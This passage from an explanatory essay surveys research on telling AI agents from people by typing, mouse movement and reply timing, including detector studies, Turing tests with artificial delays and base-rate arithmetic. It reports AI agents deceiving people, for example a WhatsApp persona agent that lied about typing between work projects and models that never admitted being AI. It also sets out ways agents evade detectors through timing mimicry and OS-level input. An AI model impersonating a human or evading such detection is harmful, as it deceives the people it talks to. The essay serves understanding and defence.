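| Skyvern | 11 ms | 9.5 ms | 580 words a minute |
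| Browser Use | 10 ms | 5.3 ms | 770 words a minute |
| Claude, when told to type | 0.9 ms | 0.6 ms | 8,000 words a minute |

Even Manus, the slowest of these agents, typed four times as fast as the students. Skyvern enters long texts faster than the table shows, because it inserts everything except the last 20 characters at once. The agents also typed far more evenly. The gaps between keystrokes had a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds for students and less than one millisecond for each of the four agents. Students often pressed the next key before releasing the previous one.

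These keystroke times depend on the browser and the software that presses the keys, so they are a poor measure of how fast the model works. Browser Use's code holds each key for 1 millisecond and waits 18 milliseconds before pressing the next, but the page recorded holds of about 10 milliseconds and gaps of about 5. Wang and colleagues think the browser was handling delayed key events in batches.

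Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students did, though for different reasons. Manus cleared each field before filling it, and Skyvern repeatedly typed some text, deleted all of it and typed something similar.

Agents scrolled in jumps, while people scrolled more continuously. Skyvern and Manus tended to jump straight to the target item, which suggests that they had located it from the page's code. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in several short bursts, as if inspecting one screenful at a time. The clearest difference was in mouse movement. A student's pointer left a continuous trail, whereas an agent's produced a single movement event where it was about to click.

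The near-perfect scores apply only to tasks that the classifier had seen in training. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser details raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. Confusing one agent with another counts as an error in these scores, so they do not show how many people the classifier would mistake for agents.

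To stop an agent before it submits a message, a site also has to identify it quickly. The agents typically finished a whole task within three minutes. The classifier's accuracy levelled off after about three minutes of behavioural data, or about one minute when it also used the browser details.

### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also tested the free bot protection from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web. They turned on both of its settings against AI bots and gave the seven agents the same tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six completed the tasks. Cloudflare probably blocked Manus because it is in the company's directory of bots that identify themselves, not because of its behaviour.

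FP-Agent detected all seven, but it had trained on hundreds of sessions from each. Cloudflare's free settings mainly target known crawlers and assistants. The comparison therefore shows that most browsing agents can get past this basic protection, but it does not test Cloudflare's more advanced products.

One of those products, a Cloudflare system that Elmore and Wolters describe in *Introducing Precursor*, does use behaviour. It follows pointer movement, typing rhythm and page visibility throughout a visit and checks whether they are consistent with each other, for example whether key presses occur only when a text field is active. It records when the visitor presses keys, but not which keys. Elmore and Wolters argue that software can imitate a person briefly, but that keeping this up for a whole session is difficult. They give no accuracy figures.

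*Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, a later Cloudflare post by Lee and Elmore, suggests that one label per visit may not be enough. They report that Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 domains in one day, and that behaviour often changes from human to agent and back within a session. For example, a shopper might browse a store and then have an assistant complete the purchase. A site that blocked the whole of this mixed-control session would turn away a real customer. Lee and Elmore don't say how common such sessions are or how Cloudflare confirmed who was in control.

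### Telling agents apart

Website operators may also want to know which agent is visiting. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Whose Agent Are You?* using six agents: AutoGen, Browser Use, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Skyvern. They ran each agent 30 times on a series of short web tasks, had 30 people do the same tasks, and collected visits from three conventional web crawlers.

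On-page behaviour alone was enough to classify every agent and human session correctly. The crawlers did not run the recording script, so they left no behaviour to compare. Classification based on when visitors requested pages and files was 86% accurate. This request timing is the study's closest equivalent to the intervals a correspondent sees, and it was least reliable for classifying people, with an F1 score of 0.54.

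The test pages probably contributed to the perfect result for behaviour, because the classifier could use which pages a visitor had opened and which tasks it had completed. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Skyvern skipped the last task in all 30 runs, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked a button that appeared when the pointer was over a panel. An ordinary contact form would not reveal these differences. All 30 people also used a laptop belonging to the researchers, which may have made their behaviour look more alike than it would on their own devices.

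Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini each pressed about 40 to 70 keys per session, whereas in FP-Agent, ChatGPT Agent pasted its text and Claude normally pressed no keys. Wang and colleagues tested Claude as a browser extension, while Kang and colleagues tested a version that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. A company's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate how its agents type.

Kang and colleagues also recorded more than 150 pixels of pointer travel on one page for these three agents, which they interpret as real movement between clicks. But a pointer that jumps between buttons also covers distance, so this figure does not necessarily conflict with FP-Agent's.

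### Detectors with no category for agents

Many bot detectors sort visitors into just two classes, people and bots. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, investigated how such detectors classify AI agents. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a widely used program for automating browsers. The agent's ten tasks included filling in forms, logging in, searching and reading several linked pages.

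The researchers trained four detectors on people and bots, without any examples of agents, and then tested them on the 1,025 agent sessions. A simple neural network mistook agents for people in 39.1% of sessions, a more elaborate one called SAINT in 34.5%, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, in 30.0%. The fourth, XGBoost, classified every agent as a bot.

Next, the researchers trained three detectors with agents as a separate class. They ran each detector ten times on different random samples, and in all 30 runs the detectors identified every agent and mislabelled nothing else as an agent.

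Choudhary and colleagues attribute this improvement to the third class. But the new detectors had also trained on agents, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes. They acknowledge that a two-class detector would catch agents if its training data labelled them as bots. The site could not then treat an agent shopping for a customer differently from a spam bot.

The researchers also tested 1,274 agent sessions altered to look more human, at four levels of sophistication. No detector missed any of them. The paper reports 22,990 predictions without a miss, but these come from classifying the same 2,299 sessions in each of ten runs. Those sessions include the 1,025 unaltered ones, most of which each detector had trained on. Only about 154 unaltered agent sessions per run were new to the detector, so a perfect score is compatible with missing up to 2.4% of agents.

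### Why the signal came from the software

Choudhary and colleagues had expected agents to reveal themselves through a cycle of pausing, thinking and acting. An agent waits while the model reads the page and chooses what to do, and then the software carries out a burst of actions. The researchers designed four features to capture this:

- how much the gaps between actions varied
- whether the gaps fell into a short group and a long group
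- how many of the actions came in bursts
- how long the visitor waited before the first action

Detection did not require any of these four features. The researchers started with 17 features and removed them one at a time until only two remained, the rate of pointer-movement events and the variation in how long clicks lasted. With those two, the detector still caught every agent, altered or not. With the movement rate alone, it caught only 70% of the unaltered agents.

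Both features depend on how the input reaches the browser. When a person moves a mouse, the device sends a stream of small changes in position, and a click lasts about a tenth of a second. Playwright can instead send a click command directly to the browser. That click lasts less than two milliseconds, with little or no pointer movement before it. Making the pointer paths look more human did not hide these traces.

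The detector therefore detects automation software, whether an AI model or a fixed set of rules controls it. A script using Playwright could leave the same traces. The study cannot show whether its detectors would distinguish such a script from an agent, because the researchers recorded no real bots. They simulated 5,000 by drawing each feature's values from assumed distributions.

The human data are also limited because they come from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. These people only moved and clicked a mouse. Removing the typing and scrolling features did not affect the detection of agents. But someone solving a mouse puzzle probably moves the pointer much more than someone reading an article, so the remaining features could still reflect the task. Different systems also recorded the human and agent sessions, and a classifier can learn to tell those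 systems apart.

FP-Agent makes it unlikely that these problems explain the whole result. The students and agents in the study did the same tasks on the same site, and the missing pointer trail still distinguished the two groups.

Some people produce no mouse movement either. Phone users have no mouse, and people who navigate by keyboard or with a screen reader may press a button without moving a pointer. Password managers fill in fields without key presses. A site that treated missing mouse movement as proof of an agent would block many of these people.

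### Pauses between actions

Akamai, which sells web security services, emphasizes pauses more. It reports that agents often pause for 2 to 3 seconds between mouse actions, and attributes this to the agent "thinking". The explanation is plausible, since a model often needs a few seconds to answer, but the vendor's figure needs independent confirmation. People also pause for a few seconds to read.

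Akamai built a classifier that treats mouse events somewhat like words in a sentence, to judge sessions with only a few events. The people it wrongly flagged tended to have opened a page, clicked one link and left. Akamai expects that adding the average gap between events and its standard deviation would reduce these errors.

Akamai's observation is compatible with the findings of Choudhary and colleagues. Agents may well pause between actions, but the pauses add little to a detector that already uses the missing mouse movement. If removing a feature doesn't reduce accuracy, the other features are sufficient, but the removed one may still contain information.

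Pauses are more useful when every visitor uses the same input software. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models browse Wikipedia and Amazon through one harness and trained a classifier to tell the models apart. The most informative features were how much the gaps between actions varied, the average gap between clicks and the delay before the first action. The classifier's average F1 score rose from 0.27 after ten events to 0.75 for complete sessions, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing.

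This study shows that different models work at different tempos. The researchers assumed that the site already knew the visitor was an agent, so their results do not show that pauses can separate agents from people. Random delays weakened the classifier, but its performance largely recovered once the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions.

### If the input software changes

The classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues built for one harness did little better than chance on another. Training on both brought the F1 score to between 0.74 and 0.81. A detector may therefore need new examples whenever agents adopt different software, even if the models behind them stay the same.

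The agent that Choudhary and colleagues tested used Playwright. They expect similar results from other programs that control Chrome through the same channel, though they did not test any. Some agents instead send their input through the operating system, as a physical mouse and keyboard do. The browser handles this like any other input, so the traces of automation that their detector relies on may be missing altogether. Choudhary and colleagues believe such agents would probably escape detection.

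A visitor's choices depend less on the input software than typing, scrolling and mouse movement do. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to three AI models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks tested abilities such as memory, planning and perception. On 13 of them, the models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's.

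People and models still differed in how they did these 13 tasks. On CAPTCHAs, for instance, they did equally well but clicked the images in different orders. A classifier that used such patterns to tell them apart averaged 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.55 for one that used only task scores.

This method also has drawbacks. A visitor has to complete a test, which can take up to a minute, whereas the other signals come from whatever the visitor was already doing. Models that the researchers had trained on human choices also behaved much more like people on three of the tasks. Three of the paper's four authors work for the company Proof of Human, which may have a commercial interest in such tests.

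### Why email recipients see none of this

An ordinary email contains the finished message and some delivery records, but not the key presses, pauses or deleted drafts that went into writing it. The recipient's mail program cannot reconstruct these, so none of the detectors described here would help someone like Schneier or Shevlin.

If an agent writes in a webmail page, the webmail provider can record how it types and clicks. The AI Village agent that thanked Rob Pike used Gmail's ordinary web page, so Google could have recorded this behavior, but Pike received only the text. When an agent sends mail through a programming interface, even the provider has no typing to record.

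On forums and in chat windows, too, the site's owner can record how a visitor wrote a message, but other users see only the message and when it appeared.

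## When agents imitate human timing

An operator who wants an agent to pass for a person can delay its replies, space out its messages and keep it quiet at night. How well this works depends on how closely the agent's timing matches a person's and on who is examining it.

Suppose an observer sees only timestamps, and half of all senders are agents. The lowest average error the observer can achieve is

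(1 − *d*) / 2

where *d* is the total variation distance between human and agent timing. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives this formula for AI-written text, but it is a standard result that holds for any kind of observation. The distance is 0 if people and agents time their messages identically, and the observer can then only guess. It is 1 if no pattern that people produce ever comes from an agent, and the observer then need never be wrong.

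Between these extremes, *d* is the largest possible gap between the share of agents that a test catches and the share of people it wrongly flags. Suppose agents answer 30% of messages within a minute and people answer 20%, and their delays do not otherwise differ. Flagging senders whose one reply came within a minute catches 30% of agents and wrongly flags 20% of people. No other test based on one reply has a larger gap, so *d* is 0.1. The test is wrong about 70% of agents and 20% of people, or 45% on average, and better software cannot lower that average using a single delay.

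### How small differences add up

An observer with many messages from the same sender can do much better. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social media account with many posts. If the posts are independent, *d* for the whole collection approaches 1 as the posts accumulate, and the lowest possible error shrinks exponentially. The table continues the example above, with an observer who counts how many of a sender's replies came within a minute.

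| Replies observed | Lowest average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 200 | 5% |
| 400 | 1% |

The number of replies the observer needs grows roughly as 1/*d*². If the agent answered 25% of messages within a minute instead of 30%, *d* for one reply would be 0.05, and the observer would need about 750 replies to reduce the error to 5%. The observer needs far fewer if the agent sometimes does something no person can do, such as composing 200 words in a second.

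Real replies are not independent. Someone at a desk may send ten quick replies in a row, and together these may reveal little more than the first. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes a version of the result for samples that fall into such groups. An observer will usually learn more from ten replies spread over ten days than from ten sent in one evening.

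The order of the delays can also expose an agent. Suppose software records a person's delays and replays them in random order. If the person took eight hours to answer messages that arrived at midnight and two minutes to answer those that arrived at noon, the software may answer a midnight message in two minutes and a noon message in eight hours. The distance between the software's timing and the person's is therefore large when whole sequences are compared, even though it is 0 for single delays.

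The formula describes an ideal observer who knows exactly how people and agents time their messages, which real observers do not know. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution, and the same is true of timing, since a night-shift nurse and an office worker have very different rhythms. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that a researcher can run an AI system as often as necessary to learn how it behaves, but cannot do the same with a stranger. This also applies to timing, where even the AI system's behavior is hard to learn because each operator can choose different delays.

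More messages never make an ideal observer worse at telling agents from people, but they don't guarantee an answer. If an agent's timing matches that of some plausible person, the observer cannot rule that person out, no matter how many messages there are.

### Turing tests with added delays

Most experiments have tested whether people notice a machine, and people are easier for an agent to fool than an ideal observer. In a Turing test, an interrogator chats by text and tries to tell a person from a machine. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran one with 284 participants in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator talked to a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes.

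In a Turing test study, researchers delayed every AI message. The delay grew with the length of the incoming message, to imitate reading, and with the length of the reply, to imitate typing. It also included a random amount of time to imitate thinking. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person, interrogators chose it as the human in 73% of games.

The delays alone did not produce this result. GPT-4.5 without the persona had the same delays, but interrogators chose it in only 36% of games. They chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%. Every AI system in the study had delays, so the results can't show how much they helped.

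Interrogators also had little timing information to go on. The median game contained eight messages, and a typing animation appeared after two to five seconds whether or not anyone had begun to type. Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing the style of the language or the flow of the conversation.

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with more direct evidence on delays. Each interrogator talked to one partner, either a person or an AI system. The best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. Finding a human partner takes time, so an instant match would have revealed the machine. To prevent this, the researchers set the wait before each AI game to the average wait for the last five human matches.

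Some interrogators cited slow replies as a reason for deciding that their partner was human. They did so about equally often for people and for machines, which Jones and Bergen took as a sign that the delays were well calibrated. This shows that an artificial delay can help persuade someone that a machine is human. The artificial delays could still have been distributed differently from the human ones, because an interrogator who finds a reply slow is not measuring how the delays vary.

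Longer conversations give an ideal observer more evidence, but people may not be able to use it. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), the length of a discussion had no significant effect on how well participants told real online discussions from simulated ones. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finnish with no time limit, though only 36 people completed the experiment. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

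### Imitating a particular person

Friends should be harder to fool than strangers, because they know how quickly someone usually texts. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues tested this in *Who are you?* (2026) with the Personal Imitation Game. Their system used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, and ten years of messages to imitate the paper's lead author. Twenty of his friends and colleagues took part without knowing that an AI was involved.

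In ten rounds, the system and a friend both posed as the author, and the interrogator picked the system seven times. In another twenty rounds, the system played against the author himself, and the interrogator picked the author 13 times. Neither result differs significantly from guessing, but the samples are very small. Thirteen out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from 43% to 82%. Friends might therefore be unable to tell the author from the system, or they might identify him correctly four times in five.

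The system paused for at least ten seconds before each reply and then displayed the text at a typing speed of 40 words a minute. Each reply took about 25 seconds in total, with very little variation. People's replies in the study had a median delay of 26 seconds, but the mean was 35 because some took much longer. The system matched the typical human delay but not how much human delays vary.

None of the participants seems to have noticed the delays. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 said they had suspected one, but none mentioned the delays. The question itself may have prompted some of these suspicions. In an earlier part of the study, in which all the players were human, participants also rarely used reply speed to recognise their friends.

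A program that measured the delays would probably have detected how regular they were, since the system sent an average of 14 messages per game in the first set of rounds. The comparison is not perfectly fair to the system, because the author was answering two interrogators at once in the head-to-head rounds, which probably lengthened some of the human delays. Even so, the study suggests that timing can fool people and still be easy for software to detect.

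### A week on WhatsApp

An agent that writes for several days has more to imitate, including sleep and the habit of starting conversations. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 2025) studied this while investigating romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend people online for weeks before persuading them to make fake investments. The researchers had 22 participants chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. Participants believed both were people, but one was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

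The agent's software broke long replies into several short messages, simulated typing and added random delays on the order of minutes. The agent stayed offline overnight but still answered participants who wrote late. After a long silence, a language model judged whether the participant seemed open to more conversation, and the agent then sent a light message to restart the chat.

Participants trusted the agent significantly more than the human partner. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the agent and 18% for the human. The difference was about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps for different reasons. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better.

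Participants also sent the agent 70–80% of their messages. Many liked how attentive and positive it was. Its timing may also have contributed, since a partner who reliably answers within minutes gives people more chances to write back. The study did not test the effect of the delays separately from that of the conversation.

Asking the agent whether it was an AI would not have helped. In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the agent's instructions, which told it to keep up a human persona. They tried five challenges on each model, from "Are you a bot?" to an appeal to ethics, 20 times each. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may respond differently. The agent that wrote to Schneier as "Tenner" had the opposite instruction.

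### Did timing give the agent away?

At the end of the week, the researchers told participants that one partner had been an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. Gressel and colleagues suggest that the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias, meaning that participants overlooked or excused oddities during the week and saw them as signs of a machine only after learning that one partner was an AI.

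Hindsight bias can explain why people felt afterwards that they should have known, but not how they picked the right partner. If all 22 had guessed, the chance of 20 or more being right would have been about six in 100,000. The chats must therefore have contained usable cues, though most participants did not act on them during the week.

The cues may not have involved timing. Before participants chose, the researchers told them that the AI was "designed to build trust". Participants trusted the agent more on average, so someone could have picked it on that basis without noticing anything mechanical. The doubts participants reported having during the week came mostly from how much the agent seemed to know. The agent also made mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself twice.

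In one participant's account, a claim about timing helped the agent allay suspicion. The participant had become suspicious because the answers were so kind, and asked the agent whether it was using AI. The agent replied that it was typing in between work projects. The participant believed this, which gave them an innocent explanation for the way the agent wrote.

Timing could still have helped some participants choose. A partner who takes a few minutes to reply, every day for a week, might seem unusually dependable compared with one who has other commitments. The researchers asked participants for their reasons but do not report the answers. They logged all the chats but do not compare the two partners' delays. Comparing them would show whether the timing differed, but not whether participants noticed.

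### Whether agents can pace themselves

In all of these experiments, software outside the language model added the delays, so the model did not have to keep track of time. An operator could instead tell an agent in ordinary words to take an hour over something, but whether it does so depends on the model.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this ability on 222 tasks, including coding, web research and exam questions. They told each agent how long to work, from about a minute to 60 hours, and measured when it stopped. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the company's Codex software, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code.

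| Model | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error (1 is perfect) | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8× | 5.0× |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9× | 1.9× |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to take. It usually ran over the shortest requested times and stopped before the longest. When the researchers swapped the software, running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, most of the difference between the two models remained.

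Some agents kept to schedule by waiting. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep. In another 74, it re-checked earlier work. Sleeping is a failure in a study of how well agents use their time, but it would be good enough for an operator who wants a human-looking delay before a reply.

A language model has no internal clock and has to work out the time from its context, such as timestamps in a log. When the researchers asked agents how long a finished task had taken, their answers were close when they had such cues. Without them, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4, and the other two models were typically off by a factor of about 2.6.

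These tests measured how long agents worked on tasks, so they are only indirect evidence of when agents send messages. They suggest that an operator who relies on written instructions alone will get very different results from different models. A separate scheduler, like the Hawkes process in the simulated office, avoids this problem.

### What mimicry costs

An agent that imitates human timing loses much of its speed. At about six minutes per 200-word reply, as calculated earlier, a person can write at most 80 replies in an eight-hour day. An agent that takes 20 seconds per reply could write 1,440 in the same time, or 4,320 in 24 hours. If it has to look like one person doing the work by hand, it loses more than 98% of that 24-hour output.

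Long messages make human timing harder to imitate, because an agent that simulates typing has to wait longer before sending them. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a Turing test with group chats, AI agents wrote messages more than three times as long as people's. Simulating typing would make such agents wait more than three times as long per message, unless they learned to write less. The 17 human participants told agents and people apart with 72% accuracy.

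How much a humanlike delay hurts an agent depends on the agent's purpose. An agent running a scam over several weeks loses little by waiting a few minutes before each reply, and may even gain trust. An agent that attacks servers or tries to be the first to comment on new posts loses most of its advantage if it waits.

An agent uses almost no computing power while it waits to reply, so one operator can run hundreds of slow conversations at once. But keeping to human timing limits how many messages each apparent person can send. An operator who also wants high volume therefore needs many accounts, and a platform can compare those accounts with each other.

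### What mimicry leaves exposed

Comparing accounts works well because small differences add up across accounts as well as over time. Suppose 50 accounts use the same delay software and each sends only four replies. No recipient could conclude much from four delays, but a platform with another reason to group the accounts, such as a shared payment method, can examine all 200. In the earlier example, 200 replies reduced the lowest possible error from 45% to 5%.

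As on Moltbook, a change to shared software can also shift the timing of many accounts at once, and a server fault can stop their activity at the same time. Random delays make each account's timing look less regular but do not remove these shared events.

Operators can also try to disguise the connections between accounts. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) describes a simulated network of AI-run accounts, built partly to test detectors, whose links and interactions resemble those on human platforms. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) argues that social media bots driven by language models adapt their behaviour, which weakens detectors that rely on an account continuing to act as it did. A platform that learned to detect one pattern of coordination could therefore miss a different one.

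A single correspondent can look for delays that do not fit the message. In the Turing tests by Jones and Bergen, the software's delay depended on the number of characters and on chance, but not on the question's difficulty. If asked "How many days are there from 3 March to 17 November?", the software would take no longer to "type" the answer, 259, than to type "yes", while most people would need time to count the days or look them up.

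This clue is weak for ordinary messages because people's reply times vary for many other reasons. A person may leave an easy question for two days because of a deadline, or answer a difficult one at once because they already know the answer. An agent's random delay therefore often looks no more unusual than a person's.

A correspondent can make the timing clue stronger by choosing the questions. Schnell contrasts a detector, which must work with a finished text, with Turing's interrogator, who can ask another question. A correspondent could alternate easy and difficult questions of similar length and see whether the delays change. The test would take many questions, because people's responses would vary and someone with a calculator or chatbot open might show little difference. An operator could also have the software estimate each question's difficulty and adjust the delay to match.

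A mismatch can also appear when messages overlap. In the Personal Imitation Game, the system read messages that arrived while it was composing a reply only afterwards, whereas a person who is typing can see a new message and change their reply. One participant complained that a message "responded to everything at once" and felt like "a big wrap-up paragraph". Wellyanto and colleagues describe this as unnatural summarising, but the messages that accumulated during the delay may have contributed.

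Longer delays can also make a reply's wording out of date. If the software writes a reply at 9 a.m. and holds it until 3 p.m., the recipient may get a "good morning" in the afternoon or a question about a meeting that has already ended. Writing the reply just before sending avoids this, but the model must then take account of how much time has passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents often misjudged whether information was recent enough to rely on, even when they had timestamps.

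The hardest part of imitating human timing is keeping up a life that explains it. Jones and Bergen gave each AI system a home city, and for one of their two groups of participants they favoured cities where people were likely to be awake at that hour. That is enough for a five-minute conversation. Over weeks, an agent that claims to live in Mumbai has to fit its timing to the city's nights and public holidays, and one that claims to have a job has to be unavailable for some hours. On the fourth day of the WhatsApp study, the agent pretended to be ill and wrote in a subdued, reflective mood, but a real illness would probably also have changed when it replied.

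The same agent was only partly convincing at night. It did not start conversations overnight, but it still replied to participants who wrote late. Someone who got an answer at 3 a.m. several nights in a row would have had reason to wonder whether it slept at all.

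## How much a timing signal proves

The chance that a flagged sender is an agent depends on the test's accuracy and on the base rate, the share of all senders who are agents. Suppose 200 of 10,000 senders (2%) are agents and the other 9,800 are people. A timing test that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of people will flag 180 agents and 490 people, so only about 27% of the flagged senders are agents.

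If timing mimicry cuts the catch rate to 20%, the test flags 40 agents and the same 490 people, so the share of flagged senders who are agents falls to about 7.5%. Mimicry also raises the chance that a sender who passes the test is an agent. That chance goes from 0.2% to 1.7%, which is hardly lower than before the test.

The same timing test can be nearly useless in one inbox and fairly reliable in another, depending on what share of the email comes from agents. That share is probably larger for a journalist who covers AI than for a dentist.

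| Base rate | Chance that a flagged sender is an agent | The same, with mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 27% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 82% | 50% |
| 50% | 95% | 80% |

### Combining signals

The strength of a signal, separate from the base rate, is its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the signal from an agent divided by the probability of seeing it from a person. For the test above it is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it:

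odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. The test multiplies those odds by 18, giving 18 to 49, or 27% again. *An algorithm for forensic toolmark comparisons* (2023) notes that professional bodies advise forensic experts to report likelihood ratios, and warns against reading the ratio as the final odds.

A high catch rate does not guarantee a high likelihood ratio. When Choudhary and colleagues trained a browser detector on a single feature, the straightness of the pointer's path, it caught every agent because it labelled every visitor an agent. Its likelihood ratio was 1, so being flagged was no evidence that a visitor was an agent.

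If two signals are independent among agents and among people, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose fast replies and regular activity each have a ratio of 18. Their combined ratio is 324, so if 2% of senders are agents, a sender who shows both signals has an 87% chance of being one.

Reply speed and regular activity are often not independent. A person who uses software for canned replies may also use it to schedule messages, and so trigger both tests. Suppose that 40% of the people flagged for speed are also flagged for regularity, compared with 95% of the agents flagged for speed. The likelihood ratio for regularity is then only about 2.4, and the final probability is 47%, compared with 87% if the signals were independent.

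Agents can also show one of the two signals without the other. An agent that wakes for each incoming email may reply fast but irregularly, while one that wakes on a heartbeat may act regularly but reply late. A rule that required both would miss many agents of either kind.

Adding more measurements does not always add evidence. Choudhary and colleagues found that dropping eight of their 17 features raised the detector's overall score from 0.987 to 0.996. Many of the features reflected the same automation software, so multiplying their ratios would have counted one fact several times.

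### Automation, authorship and direction

"Was this an agent?" combines three questions whose answers vary independently: whether software sent the message, whether a model chose the content, and whether a person directed the act.

| What happened | Automated sending? | Model chose the content? | Person directed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone schedules their own email for 9 a.m. | Yes | No | Yes |
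| Someone sends a chatbot's draft by hand | No | Yes | Yes |
| An operator has an agent post a fixed text | Yes | No | Yes |
| An operator orders a complaint and the agent writes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent chooses a recipient and writes unprompted | Yes | Yes | No |

Timing is most useful as evidence of automation. Continuous activity for several days, or a long reply within seconds, can make it very likely that software was involved.

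A timing signal is much weaker evidence of authorship. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that agents can access the web in nearly all the same ways as people and conventional bots, and that scripts can use agent software to pose as agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, compared an agent with a "behavioural twin" that ran the same commands and made network connections in the same pattern but contacted a different remote service. A detector that looked only at behaviour had to flag both or neither. The paper's own detector told them apart by checking whether the remote service was a language model, but an email recipient cannot see that.

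Timing is weakest as evidence of whether a person directed the activity. For instance, the MJ Rathbun account's 59 hours of activity could not establish whether its operator had ordered the attack.

Uncertainty about each question lowers the probability of the whole claim. Suppose an account's activity makes it 99% likely that its messages are automated, a model chose the content of half of such messages, and half of those were sent without a specific order. The chance that a given message was the agent's own act is then 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 25%.

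When an agent and a person share an account, the sender can change from one message to the next. If the agent sends 95 of the account's 100 messages and the person sends five, the label "agent" is right for 95% of the messages, but the five exceptions may include the one that caused a dispute.

Longjohn and Smyth (2024), in *Likelihood ratios for changepoints in categorical event data*, study a related forensic problem. They compare the hypothesis that one person produced all of an account's activity with the hypothesis that someone else took over, as after a hack. Control of an agent's account may change many times a day, which is a harder case than a single takeover.

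An investigator with access to the operator's records might be able to show that the agent's public posts cluster around the operator's private messages. *Quantifying the association between discrete event time series* (Galbraith, Smyth and Stern, 2020) describes a method that could help, which measures whether two kinds of event tend to occur close together in time. The investigator would still have to read the messages to find out whether they were orders.

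### People whom detectors flagged

The best-documented false positives come from research on Twitter bots. Much of that research relied on Botometer, a tool that scored accounts from 0 (probably human) to 1 (probably a bot). Botometer used other signals as well as timing, but it shows how false positives add up when most accounts belong to people.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months. They chose mostly easy cases, including members of the German and US parliaments and self-declared bots. They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, to match an earlier estimate for Twitter as a whole.

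At a threshold of 0.76, taken from a previous study, the tool missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged belonged to people. These figures imply that it flagged only about 2.5% of people. When the human accounts were those of German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts belonged to people.

Botometer's creators suggested that some of the politicians' accounts might really be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians the tool had wrongly flagged as bots and found automation in one account, which copied its owner's Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive, so the tool had little recent activity to analyse.

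The scores also changed enough over the three months that 7.4% of the German politicians had scores on both sides of the threshold. A platform that tested accounts daily and acted the first time one crossed the line would therefore flag more people than one that tested them on a single day. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser note that a later version of Botometer performed better overall.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found no social bots among them. They were looking for automated accounts that malicious actors run to manipulate opinion, so harmless automation would not have counted. They also argue that the usual method of estimating the prevalence of social bots is fundamentally flawed.

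Counting flagged accounts can greatly overstate the number of agents. The test in the opening example flags 6.7% of senders when only 2% are agents. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for this, but a small mistake in those rates can distort the estimate. If the test actually flags 6% of human senders and the researcher assumes 5%, the corrected estimate is about 3.2% instead of 2%.

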